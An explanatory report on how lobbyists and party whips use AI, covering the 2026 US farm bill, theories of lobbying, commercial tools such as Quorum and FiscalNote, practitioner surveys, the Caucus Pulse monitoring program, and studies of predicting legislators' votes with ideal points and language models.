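# AI assistance for lobbying and for winning votes in legislatures

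## What do lobbyists and party whips do, and which parts can a language model take on?

AI assistance for lobbying is the use of language models to study legislators, write appeals to them and plan how to build a majority. Lobbyists and party whips have long done this work by hand. Lobbyists try to influence public officials' decisions on behalf of an interest, usually for pay. A whip is a party official in a legislature who counts how members intend to vote and works to secure their votes. The word comes from fox hunting, where a "whipper in" kept the hounds from leaving the pack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Leadership* (2002).

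A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to read documents, answer questions about them and write new ones. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, to work through a multi-step task without a person directing each step.

### One bill, from draft to floor

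The US farm bill of 2026 illustrates when each job is needed. Congress renews this law roughly every five years, and the 2026 version was 802 pages long and covered subsidies, trade, livestock and pesticides, according to The New Lede's *House Farm Bill clears committee with controversial pesticide and livestock provisions intact* (2026).

Drafting comes first, and a few words can matter a great deal. Coppess (2026), in *Chemical Collision*, examined two clauses that the House Agriculture Committee had placed in the part of the farm bill on specialty crops. One looked like a rule about uniform pesticide labels, but it contained the phrase "penalize or hold liable", which would have stopped states and courts from holding manufacturers liable for their products. The other would have stopped towns from restricting spraying near schools and playgrounds. Manufacturers had sought similar protection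 before. In July 2025 a House committee kept a rider in a spending bill that critics said would shield them from lawsuits (The New Lede, *After contentious US committee vote, Bayer and allies a step closer*, 2025). Representative Thomas Massie, who opposed the clauses, said that Bayer, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, had spent over $9 million lobbying for the exemption (quoted in The New American, *Farm Bill Pushes Federal Control Over Pesticide Warnings, Sparks Backlash*).

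The committee then held a markup, a session in which members debate and amend the text. According to *Farm Bill Strips Protections from Pesticides for Farmers, Consumers, and the Environment* (2026), by the advocacy group Beyond Pesticides, the committee rejected an amendment against the pesticide clauses and approved the bill by 34 votes to 17. Throughout this stage, lobbyists bring friendly members arguments, ideas for amendments, speech material and news of the other side's plans. Whips have less to do, though they may help shape a text that their members can accept.

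Party whips' main work begins when a bill nears the floor. Before the House debates a major bill, it votes on a rule that sets the terms of debate and which amendments members may offer. On 29 April 2026, the House voted on a rule that covered the farm bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Johnson flips GOP eight rebels to advance farm bill*, Speaker Johnson could lose only one Republican, and eight voted no at some point. Roll Call's *GOP leaders twist arms, flip votes on mega rule* (2026) describes how leaders won them over. Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, who wanted to protect refineries, switched after assurances that leaders would revise an attached ethanol bill. Lauren Boebert of Colorado, whose own amendments leaders had shut out, switched when they pledged to work for her priorities in later talks with the Senate. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida obtained a commitment on voter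 identification, an issue unrelated to farming. The rule passed 216 to 210 after more than two hours. Leaders had also promised to delay the farm bill itself until after the next week's recess, but the House passed it the next day, 224 to 200.

By then an amendment led by Luna had removed the pesticide clauses, passing by 280 votes to 142. *Senate farm bill stumbles in committee* (Heller, 2026) reported that the bill failed in a Senate committee in August. The committee approved it on a later attempt. On 6 December the leaders of the two agriculture committees released an agreed text and urged Congress to advance it by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text* (2026).

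### Inside and outside lobbying

The clauses survived the committee, but the House removed them on the floor, largely because of pressure from outside Congress. Farm Policy News' *House Passes Farm Bill Without E15, Pesticide Protections* quotes CNBC's description of an uprising by the Make America Healthy Again movement that could have defeated the whole bill.

Political scientists call the two routes inside and outside lobbying. Inside lobbying is direct contact with officials or their staff through meetings, memos and draft amendments. Outside lobbying influences officials through the public, for example by prompting constituents to write. The American Farm Bureau Federation, which represents farmers, does this with "Take Action" links on its website, including one about the Senate committee's farm bill session (in *Farmers Pleased with Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Passage*). Kollman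 interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers for *Outside Lobbying* (1998), and stressed the groups' need to show popular support on an issue. In the formal model of *Lobbying, inside and out*, groups use inside lobbying to change a proposal's content and outside lobbying to affect its fate. The pesticide episode fits that division fairly well, though it is only one case.

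### The whip count and the pivotal member

A whip count is a running list that sorts members into yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no and no. *Growing the Vote* (Evans, 2011) uses about 30,000 pages of House leaders' archived papers to reconstruct how they make one. The majority leader asks for a count, and the whip passes the question to deputies, each responsible for particular members. The deputies report the answers and point out likely problems. Leaders then plan what participants call the "clean-up", deciding who will speak to whom and whether to change the bill.

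Whips usually start short of a majority. On party-line votes between 1997 and 2002, the Republicans' firm and leaning supporters, together with the Democrats who eventually joined them, came to about 194, which was 24 short of the 218 votes needed for a majority of the full House. Some of the missing votes come from members who say no to every inquiry but privately promise to vote yes "if needed". Evans found only 94 clear instances of this in the completed counts, because most such promises come too late for anyone to record them. He also found that excessive whipping can push members of the majority away from their leaders' position, according to Washington Monthly's 2018 review of his later book, *The Whips*.

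Evans gives several reasons why members' answers are useful even though members might exaggerate their doubts to extract favours. Members deal with the same leaders repeatedly and acquire reputations, and leaders know members' districts well enough to be hard to fool. And if a member really will vote no without some concession (a lawful change or benefit offered for support), then for practical purposes that is her position.

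Leaders use the count to find out whether any member is pivotal, meaning that member's vote decides whether the bill passes. In July 2025 Republicans held the House by 220 to 212. They could lose three votes on President Trump's tax and spending bill and still win by 217 to 215, but a fourth defection would have tied the vote, and a tied vote fails. O'Brien and Parkinson (2025), in *Inside the GOP's mission to deliver Trump's megabill*, found that House holdouts avoided asking for changes to the text because any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate, where Lisa Murkowski of Alaska held a critical vote and could have demanded more for her state.

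Whips' counts still leave the outcome of some votes uncertain. In January 2026 a handful of defectors sank a labour bill that Republican leaders supported, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP’s Hands-Off Vote Counting Adds Suspense on the House Floor* (2026). Leaders often open a vote without knowing that they can win it, and persuade members while voting is under way. Roll Call's *When a 5 minute vote takes 5 hours* (2026) describes one such vote.

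### How the two jobs differ

A whip speaks with the authority of the party and can offer things that only its leaders control, such as a change to the bill, a place on a negotiating committee or a date for another vote. A lobbyist can promise none of these, but has specialised information, clients who pay for it, and allies inside the legislature who can act on it. Lobbyists also follow an issue for years, while Evans notes in *Whip Counts* that leaders usually poll their members within days or even hours of a decision.

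Lobbyists and whips cooperate. Whips seldom ask members of the other party how they will vote, but friendly interest groups do their own canvassing, and Evans found that they regularly share the results with the whips.

### Three accounts of how lobbying works

What AI might change about lobbying depends on why lobbying works, and political scientists disagree about why it does. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes two established explanations and proposes a third.

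In the exchange account of lobbying, a group trades support, typically campaign money, for a legislator's vote or effort. No court will enforce such a bargain, so each side has reason to cheat. The evidence for bought votes is also thin. Hall and Deardorff cite an analysis of earlier farm bills that put the price of a vote at an extra $180 in contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990, amounts so small that, they remark, legislators seemed to be giving their votes away. Groups also give most to members who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if they are buying votes. The exchange account fits the whip's bargaining on the farm bill rule much better than it fits a lobbyist's everyday work.

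If votes are won mainly by trading favours, AI should affect how much members get for their votes. A leader with a better estimate of what each member would accept could stop offering more than necessary. But a member with the same tools could work out that her vote is pivotal and ask for more, so it is unclear whether members would end up with more or less. A better estimate also wouldn't make anyone's promises more reliable. O'Brien and Parkinson report that during the 2025 negotiations, several House members took notes of what the White House had promised them because they feared it would back out.

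The persuasion account holds that lobbyists influence legislators by selectively passing on information they lack, about a policy's effects or about opinion in the district. Legislators know that lobbyists gain by shading the truth, which makes this information harder to trust. They also hear from colleagues, committee staff, the White House and their own constituents, so one more message may add little. On this account, AI would change the quality of lobbyists' arguments. The gain could be smaller than it looks, because the other side can use a model too, and because a well-written memo is weaker evidence of care once anyone can produce one in a minute. Legislators' trust would still depend on the lobbyist's reputation.

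Hall and Deardorff start from the fact that lobbyists spend most of their time with members who already agree with them, which neither account explains well. They argue that lobbying is mainly a "legislative subsidy", a gift of labour and information to allies who are short of both. The subsidy gives legislators more time and staff capacity to pursue their preferences without changing those preferences.

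Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 20 of them on clean air. A lobbyist who supplies a finished speech that saves the office 10 hours has made a simple grant. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours, and if it divides them in the same proportions as before, it will spend 22 on clean air and 88 on everything else, so the lobbyist's 10 hours add 2 hours of work on clean air. Suppose instead that the lobbyist makes a matching grant, working one hour on clean air for every hour the office puts in. The office's 20 hours now do the work of 40, and because each hour it spends on clean air achieves twice as much, the office may decide to move more time there. Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying resembles a matching grant, since a legislator has to contribute access, contacts and effort that no lobbyist can supply.

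We would therefore expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest and most effective allies, ignore opponents and seldom approach the undecided. We would expect them to pursue an undecided member mainly when the member cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and its outcome is in doubt. Even then, they may work indirectly, by giving an ally in the chamber a head count and a list of waverers. However, other researchers have found groups lobbying marginal legislators as well as allies.

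The subsidy account suggests that AI would change the *amount of free labour* lobbyists give legislators. This prediction fits the technology most directly, because so much of the subsidy is research and drafting. If it is right, members who were already sympathetic would produce more amendments, speeches and bills, within the limits of their own time, and a study that looked only for changed votes would miss most of the effect. It is harder to say who would gain. Hall and Deardorff worried that subsidies tilt legislators' effort towards interests that can afford lobbyists. Cheap models could help a group with little money catch up, or let a rich one supply far more, and a legislator's office with a good model of its own might need less help from either.

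### Which tasks consist of text

| Task | The lobbyist's version | The whip's version | Mostly text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finds clauses and amendments that affect a client | Tracks what is coming to the floor and when | Yes |
| Profiling members | Studies votes, speeches and districts | Adds what each member has asked for in private | Public record yes, private history no |
| Drafting | Memos, amendments, speeches, letters | Schedules, issue papers, talking points | Yes |
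| Counting | Prepares head counts for allies | Asks members and sorts their answers | The list yes, the answers no |
| Bargaining | Suggests wording that both sides could accept | Offers concessions and has to deliver them | The options yes, the promise no |
| Meeting people | Builds trust over years | Finds members and talks them round | No |

Monitoring and drafting are the easiest parts to hand to a language model. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had an early OpenAI model judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and then draft letters to the bills' sponsors. The model did better at judging relevance than a baseline that called every bill irrelevant, and models have improved greatly since. A current model can read an 802-page bill and pick out a phrase like the one in the pesticide clause, if someone has told it what the client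 cares about.

The difficult part of counting votes is getting members' answers, not adding them up. Members speak frankly to a whip because they expect the conversation to stay private. In 2009, House Democrats were in an uproar after some of them gave journalists an internal count on health care. A whip would have to consider that expectation of privacy before putting such notes into an outside company's AI system. A model can still estimate members' positions from public votes and statements, though this is different from asking them.

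In bargaining, a model can list possible concessions and write the amendment, but someone with authority has to make the offer and be believed. A model can do less in meetings. On the night of the procedural vote in July 2025, several of the holdouts gathered in a colleague's office and would not come to the chamber, and party leaders sent people through the Capitol complex to look for them.

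## Who already uses AI to lobby or manage legislators?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nay tested a language model, GPT-3.5, as a lobbyist. Nay gave the model each bill's title, official summary and subject headings, along with a company's description of its business from its annual report to US financial regulators, and asked it to assess whether the bill might affect the company, explain its reasoning and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

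Nay compared the answers with 485 labels, each recording whether a particular bill mattered to a particular company. Most bills don't matter to most companies, so a baseline that always answered "not relevant" was right 70.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 75.1% of the time, or about 20 more correct answers than the baseline. OpenAI's previous model, a version of GPT-3, was right only 52.2% of the time. Nay took the improvement between the two models as a sign that performance on such tasks would keep rising.

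GPT-3.5 rated its confidence above 90 on 433 of the 485 questions and got 79% of those right, which implies that it got only about 40% of the others right. A rating of 90 or below was therefore a useful warning, but a lobbyist who read a rating above 90 as a probability would have trusted the model too much.

When the model then drafted letters to bills' sponsors, it showed a different weakness, because it had to be told what its client's interest was. One letter was for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill to let Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices. The model's first draft welcomed the negotiations and the bill's plan to license competitors if they failed. Nay then told the model that the company seeks profit and generally does not want regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its proposals without admitting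 to the sponsor that they would help the company. The next draft asked Medicare's administrators to take account of the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing, which is much closer to what a drug company would want.

Nay measured only how well the model judged whether a bill was relevant. The model read summaries rather than whole bills, so it could easily have missed a phrase like the one on liability in the farm bill. Nobody graded the letters or sent them to a legislator. The prompts contained nothing about the sponsor's record or district, so the model could not adapt its argument to the sponsor.

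### What lobbyists can buy

*Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, by Ackley, reported that some Washington lobbyists were cautiously trying AI that year for background research, bill analysis and client memos. "We don't really trust it yet," said Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy, where a person still read the legislation after it had been run through a model. Paul Miller, who founded a professional body for lobbyists, and others said they would resist using AI to write proposed legislation. By July 2025, FiscalNote, a company that sells policy data, was offering a tool that drafts whole bills and amendments to suit particular "stakeholders, and political contexts".

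Several companies have added language models to the legislative databases they already sold. They describe these products in their own publicity, which includes Bloomberg Government's *AI for Government Relations*, FiscalNote's *PolicyNote* and Quorum's (2026) announcement of five AI agents for government-affairs teams, the staff who deal with officials on behalf of a company, charity or trade association.

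| Product | Data it draws on | Member profiles | Forecasts | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | Bills, regulations, hearings, federal budgets and contracts, staff directories, news | Positions on issues, "networks of influence" | None on its AI page | Summaries and briefings for meetings |
| FiscalNote | Bills and regulations, transcripts, social media posts, contacts for legislators and staff | A searchable database of legislators and staff | Whether a bill will reach the floor and pass | Legislation, position statements, fact sheets |
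| Quorum | Legislative records, public statements, campaign donations, the customer's own notes of meetings | A briefing on each person before a meeting | None among the five agents | Emails to legislators, letter-writing campaigns |

A smaller competitor, USLege (2025), advertises live video of government meetings, a contact database and an agent that sends alerts and "tailored content".

Quorum goes furthest in tailoring messages to individuals. In *Make Every Lawmaker Interaction Count* (2026), a user asks Quorum's assistant, Quincy, to prepare for a meeting with Senator Baldwin. Quincy lists her committee assignments, recent bills and public positions, along with more than 900 contacts the user's organisation has logged with her office, and suggests an opening line based on that history. In a second example, Quincy finds the name of a congressman's chief of staff and writes to him or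 her about a bill. Quorum promises emails "that get responses" but gives no response rates.

Quorum's agents also start work without a request. One drafts an email to legislative staff from each new press release the customer issues. Another suggests a new letter-writing campaign 30 days after the last one and helps to write it. CiviClick and Speak4 compete with Quorum in the business of letter-writing campaigns. When a meeting with an official ends, a third agent prompts the user to record what happened. Quorum says nothing goes out until a user acts. How much protection that gives depends on how carefully users read a queue of finished drafts, and customers buy the software to spend less time on each one.

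FiscalNote also sells forecasts. *Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote* (Stowe, 2025) explains that each bill receives two scores per chamber, one for how likely it is to reach the floor and one for how likely it is to pass once there. The first depends mainly on sponsors, timing and committees, and the second on past votes and relationships between legislators. Stowe gives no accuracy figure, but Above the Law (2015) reported that FiscalNote claimed over 94% accuracy for an earlier product, Prophecy. Such a figure means little unless the seller says which bills it covers. Quorum's *Resource constraints, impending election pressures compound advocacy complexity* (2024) reports that Congress had so far enacted only 0.37% of the bills before it, so a forecaster who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right more than 99% of the time.

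FiscalNote now offers a connection that feeds its data into Claude or ChatGPT, so customers can ask questions about its records without working inside its own product. Bloomberg Government warns against using such general-purpose tools, saying they may expose confidential strategy or invent facts. Both risks are real, though Bloomberg Government sells a competing product.

### How many people use it

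More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a study by the campaign group Public Citizen that Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street*. This often-quoted statistic counts lobbyists who tried to shape AI policy, whether or not they used AI to do it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) also covers lobbying about AI, and reports almost $130 million in fees for the year, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Researchers can count this work because federal lobbyists have to disclose the issues they lobby on, but lobbyists don't have to disclose whether they used AI to write their memos.

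The main evidence on lobbying *with* AI comes from surveys, most of them run by companies that sell the tools. In May 2024, Quorum polled 225 people who work in government affairs and found that 64% were not using AI. A year later, according to Quorum's *Benchmarking Your Team* (2025), 53.8% of just over 200 respondents were using it, and about 27% felt "cautious and unsure".

FiscalNote's *The 2025 State of Government Affairs* (2025) drew on a much larger sample of nearly 1,000 people, most of whom worked for corporations. Only 11% said they did not use AI tools, which suggests that close to nine in ten did. But when asked which tools they relied on to do their jobs, 34% named generative AI. Quorum's figure for the same year falls between the two. The reported share of lobbyists who use AI therefore depends heavily on the question asked, and perhaps on whether people count AI features in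 software they already had.

In the 2025 FiscalNote survey, 42% of respondents used AI to produce content such as reports and speeches, 30% to analyse or summarise bills, and 21% for "stakeholder mapping and engagement", or working out who matters on an issue and how to approach them. The uses closest to this report's subject were less common than producing content.

Reported use of AI was much higher the next year, though some of the increase may come from a change in who answered the survey. FiscalNote's *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), published in January, put the use of AI for bill analysis at 54% and for brainstorming at 57%, up from 29%. The share using AI to understand a new law's impact rose from 18% to 33%. But the survey had only 181 respondents, and 63% of them worked mainly on state government, against 24% the year before. The change in sample also makes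 it harder to interpret a drop in employers' enthusiasm. The share who were "very open" to AI fell from 57% to 41%, while the share who were open but cautious rose from 25% to 46%.

Campaign consultants report using AI more often than any of these groups. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members between 7 and 15 March 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). Of those surveyed, 83% used AI at least weekly, up from 59% in 2025, and 57% used it daily. More Republicans than Democrats used it daily (64% to 49%). Only 13% actively used AI agents in their work, though another 26% had experimented with them.

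These consultants mostly work on election and ballot measure campaigns. About a third (35%) do issue advocacy, which can include outside lobbying, but only 3% work in corporate affairs, so their figures are a poor guide to how often lobbyists use AI before meeting a legislator.

### What lobbyists say still depends on people

Lobbyists' own descriptions match the surveys fairly well. Cnockaert (2026) interviewed several in Canada for *AI in lobbying*. Some firms there are building their own AI software, while others avoid AI altogether. Muhammad Ali of Crestview Strategy uses AI to summarise what a politician has said on an issue over time and to transcribe news conferences. Christian von Donat of Impact Public Affairs had not used ChatGPT. Chris Moffatt Armes, who founded a Canadian tracking platform, sees the most promise for charities and people who work alone, because searching by meaning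 can find relevant passages that a list of keywords would miss.

Several of them said they check the output closely, and they have reason to. Dustin Perchal, who runs advocacy at the ALS Association, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, used AI to compare research funding in two years' spending bills when there was little time to respond. He said in Quorum's *What High-Performing Government Affairs Teams Look Like in 2026* (2026) that every outside AI tool he used had given him incorrect information at some point. Canada's Lobbying Commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert that AI often confuses the federal lobbying rules with those of other jurisdictions, and that nobody should rely on it to decide whether they are complying.

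Nearly all of the lobbyists say AI will not replace personal relationships. In Quorum's 2025 survey, 91.9% called face-to-face engagement the most effective way to influence policymakers, up from 69% the year before. But their jobs depend on this being true, and a survey of their opinions can't measure how much meetings influence policymakers.

Rob LeForte, president of the firm First Lake Solutions, gave Cnockaert a more specific reason. He said much of what a lobbyist knows about MPs, their staff and public servants never appears online, because lobbyists learn it over coffee and at receptions. A model that has only public sources would lack, for example, the information that a committee chair privately disagrees with her stated position. The problem is missing information more than limited intelligence, so a better model alone would not solve it.

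Lobbyists can narrow the gap by writing down what they learn, as they do in Quorum's meeting records. A firm that has logged 900 contacts with one senator's office has put part of its lobbyists' private knowledge where a model can read it. The firm then depends less on any one lobbyist's memory. But the software still lacks whatever lobbyists don't enter, and a legislator might confide less if she learned that what she said was going into a database.

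Some lobbyists also use a model to rehearse meetings with policymakers. In March 2026 the Public Affairs Council, an association for public affairs professionals, ran a training session on AI. Its slides, *Delivering & measuring value with AI* (2026), describe the method. The lobbyist uploads the policymaker's CV, speeches and position papers so that the model can pick up "patterns of thought and language". The lobbyist then enters the messages and requests planned for the meeting and asks the model to react to each one as the policymaker would. Next, the model suggests conversation starters and things the policymaker may care about. Finally, it plays the policymaker in a mock interview and asks hard questions one at a time.

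Imitating a particular policymaker goes well beyond Nay's experiment, in which the model knew nothing about the recipient. It is probably good practice for awkward questions, since the policymaker's published objections are likely to come up. It is weaker as a forecast, because the imitation is based on speeches and papers written for the public, and the slides don't compare simulated reactions with real ones. The session's advice on measuring the value of AI dealt mostly with time saved, output and the quality of documents, and listed "shifts in stakeholder positions", the outcome lobbyists seek, as one of many measures.

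New lobbyists do monitoring and note-taking while they get to know people, and von Donat said he had "absolutely heard" of AI taking over such work. If firms hire fewer juniors as a result, they may later struggle to find senior lobbyists with twenty years of contacts.

### Caucus Pulse

Party leaders' use of AI is harder to measure, since none of these surveys covers whips. One case became public on 19 November 2026, when the Washington Sun revealed that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had built an AI program called Caucus Pulse to follow what Democratic lawmakers were posting. The newspaper had found the source code in a public GitHub repository. The day before, House Democrats, who had just won a majority for the coming Congress, had voted 251 to 11 to nominate Jeffries for speaker.

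*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) gives a detailed account of the Sun's findings. The staffer built the program largely with Claude, Anthropic's model. It used paid access to the social network X to download posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly belonging to House members and journalists, and processed 114,647 posts in roughly six weeks, or about 2,700 a day. It used these posts to track factions among House Democrats, flag racist attacks on Jeffries and log which members defended him. It also wrote one-liners for him to use against Republicans.

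Caucus Pulse also gave strategic advice. After a former Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning about AI, one of the program's memos recommended that Jeffries pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". According to Mesa, it also advised him not to repeat the researcher's warnings, because Anthropic had given money to Democrats. This advice favoured the company whose model the staffer had used to build the program, though a party strategist might well give the same advice about any donor. One memo is not enough to tell whether that connection had any effect, and Mesa does not say which model wrote it. Still, the episode gives a leader's office a reason to ask where a model's advice comes from when the model's maker has an interest in that advice.

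Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material. His spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, called it "a short-lived experiment with AI in a personal capacity" that used no official resources, and said the office was dealing with the matter internally. The office also told the Sun that the House permits official use of AI and that staff may use it to monitor and collate public information. The office had spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025.

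The code is good evidence of what the program did, but it can't show whether anyone acted on the results, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts the office on that point. The description of the project as personal is harder to reconcile with the program's own text, which Walker (2026) quotes in *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. The text describes the program's user as a "research analyst in the House Democratic Leader's research and writing shop". The staffer evidently designed it around the job, though that does not establish that a supervisor knew.

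Conservative outlets attacked Caucus Pulse, as did progressives who already distrusted Jeffries. Jason Goldman, chief digital officer in the Obama White House, thought it was "probably a good idea depending on implementation" and pointed out that political offices have long employed people to collect clippings. Most of what Caucus Pulse did was similar work, on a scale that a few staff could not match by hand. A log of which members defend the leader goes a little further, because it could serve as a record of loyalty.

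It still fell short of a whip count, because the program read only public posts. A member who opposes a bill online but has promised the leadership a vote "if needed" would look like an opponent. Such a tool could help earlier, by showing that a group of members has begun to repeat the same complaint before any of them raises it with a whip.

Another congressional aide, Zachary Florman, has built his own AI tool. Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman, spent a recess making a bot that tracks action on the House floor in real time, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). In Britain, the government itself developed Parlex, which searches past parliamentary debates to help officials steer bills through Parliament.

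## Can a model predict how a legislator will vote and what might change it?

Forecasts like FiscalNote's estimate whether a bill will pass. A whip or a lobbyist also wants to know how each member will vote and what would win over opponents. Models predict most individual votes correctly, largely because most members vote with their party. They are less accurate for the members who break with it, who are the ones a whip worries about. A correct prediction also doesn't show what would change a member's vote.

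### Ideal points

Political scientists were predicting votes long before language models existed. They use each legislator's past votes to estimate her ideal point, a number that places her on a political scale. Negative numbers usually mean left and positive numbers right.

The standard method also gives each bill two numbers. The bill's weight measures how strongly a member's position affects her vote on it, and its threshold measures how hard the bill is to support. Together they give a score:

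score = (bill weight × member's position) − bill threshold

chance of a yes vote = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718

A score of zero means an even chance of a yes vote, and the chance approaches 100% as the score rises. Suppose a tax cut has a weight of 2 and a threshold of 1. A firm conservative at 1.5 has a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which gives her an 88% chance of voting yes. A moderate at 0.4 has a score of 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, for a 45% chance.

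If leaders amend the bill and its threshold falls to 0.5, the conservative's chance rises by 4 percentage points, to 92%, and the moderate's by 12, to 57%. In this model, the same amendment changes the chances most for members who were close to 50%.

Researchers estimate a bill's weight and threshold from the votes on it, so anyone forecasting before the vote has to guess both numbers from the text or from similar bills. The fall from 1 to 0.5 was also an assumption. Leaders can't tell from a member's voting record how far a particular amendment would lower the threshold.

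Ideal points can also mislead when members vote the same way for opposite reasons. A left-wing member who opposes a bill because it does too little casts the same vote as a conservative who thinks it does too much, so the standard method moves her towards the centre. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) found this problem with the "Squad", a group of left-wing Democrats in the US House. A method that allowed for protest votes placed them much further left, at about −1.3 in the 2019–2021 House. A whip who trusted the standard estimate might offer such a member a more moderate bill and push her further away.

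### Why 95% accuracy can be unimpressive

Suppose 100 members of a party vote on a bill and 6 of them defect. Someone who guesses that everybody will follow the party line is right 94% of the time but finds no defectors. A forecasting tool flags 5 members as likely defectors, and 3 of them do defect. The tool has wrongly flagged 2 members and missed 3 defectors, half the total, so its accuracy is 95%, only one percentage point better than the guess.

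A second tool flags 12 members, including all 6 defectors. Its 6 false alarms give it an accuracy of 94%, the same as the guess. Most whips would still prefer it, because they could speak to all 12 members in an afternoon and would miss no defectors. Accuracy counts an unnecessary conversation and a lost vote as equal errors. A buyer should therefore ask what share of defectors a tool finds, and what share of the members it flags actually defect. In the April 2026 vote on the farm bill rule, the Speaker could lose only one Republican, so finding half the defectors would not have been enough.

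Defectors are also the hardest members to predict. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) applied conventional machine learning to more than five million voting records from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers trained their models on earlier votes and tested them on later ones, and the best model correctly predicted between 78% and 85% of individual votes, depending on the country. It did well on party-line votes but was less accurate when members broke with their party. In December 2023, for example, it failed to predict that two Canadian Conservatives would support funding for museums and economic development against their party's position. The researchers suggest that some of these errors reflect influences missing from their data, such as coalition agreements.

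### What language models add

An ideal point reduces a member to one number. A language model can also use a bill's text, a member's speeches and a description of her career, so its predictions might reflect things that number leaves out.

Some of the first studies, such as *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), asked models to rank politicians. The usual method is to ask a model which of two senators is more liberal, repeat the question for many pairs, and turn the answers into a scale. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) applied the same method to US federal agencies. The resulting scales correlated strongly with earlier scores of how liberal or conservative people perceived each agency to be. This result is less impressive because the models were probably trained on a great deal of text about those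 agencies, perhaps including the earlier scores.

Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, ran a harder test on 225 individual members of Switzerland's lower house between 2015 and 2019. They estimated each member's ideal point, a score for political position, from a sample of 1,000 votes and asked GPT-5 to guess it. GPT-5's guesses were off by 0.75 on average, while using the party's average score for every member gave an error of only 0.30. When GPT-5 was given three worked examples and a summary of each member's committees and affiliations, its error fell to 0.58, still almost twice as large as the party average's. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-5 because the party averages were calculated from the votes themselves, but a whip also has access to those votes.

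The best version of the model placed Green members further left than they had voted, seemingly because the placement reflected the party's reputation more than its conduct. The Greens have a reputation for being to the left of the Social Democrats, but in those years they had often moved towards the centre to strengthen their alliances.

### Playing individual legislators

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) had a model predict particular votes by playing each of 432 members of the US House. For each member, the model received a profile covering the member's career, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. It then considered each bill on its merits, as the member's constituents would see it, and as the member's party leaders would. The simulated leaders voted first, and the other simulated members learned of their choices before voting.

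In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave models a short description of each of 710 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They explained each proposal by supplying speeches by representatives of the parliament's political groups, with the names removed. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) instead showed the model a speech an MEP had made in the debate and asked it to vote as that MEP.

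| Study | Models | Votes | Best result | Comparison | Did the votes come after the training data ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 | US House, 2021 onwards | 92.1% correct | 91.7% for the best older method | Not stated |
| Kreutner and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | 47 major votes in 2024 | 0.793 | 0.666 for always guessing the commonest vote | Yes for Llama, unknown for Qwen |
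| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o and four others | Seven years of European votes | 84.2% correct | 65.3% for guessing each group's usual vote | Results not separated by date |

The middle row gives weighted F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reflect both misses and false alarms for each kind of vote.

In all three studies, the model beat its baselines, but none of these is quite the comparison a whip would want. Li and colleagues did not test simply guessing that members would follow their party, so the 92% of votes they predicted correctly could include many defections or very few. The 92.1% in the table comes from a test in which the older methods could learn from 60% of the votes. When they could learn from only 20%, the language model led by more than five points. This suggests the language model would be most useful for predicting the votes of new members, who have short records.

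Yang and colleagues come closest to comparing a model with a party-line prediction. They calculated that predicting each MEP's vote from how most of their group voted on the same proposal would score 88.3%, about four points higher than GPT-4o. Nobody has that information before a vote, but a whip usually knows the party's line, which is nearly as good.

Simple rules can also beat a model at predicting whether a bill will pass. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 99 bills about AI, 38 of which had passed. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills predicted correctly. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, presumably because Congress passes so few bills. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80, and it beat the rule, with 0.89, only when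 it was also given a dated list of earlier events.

### Prediction or memory?

If a vote took place before a model's training data ended, the model may have memorized the result. On general forecasting questions, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate about events from before their training cut-off than about later ones. Le and colleagues reached 0.96 with a more elaborate system of several agents, but 64% of the bills had been decided before its models finished training.

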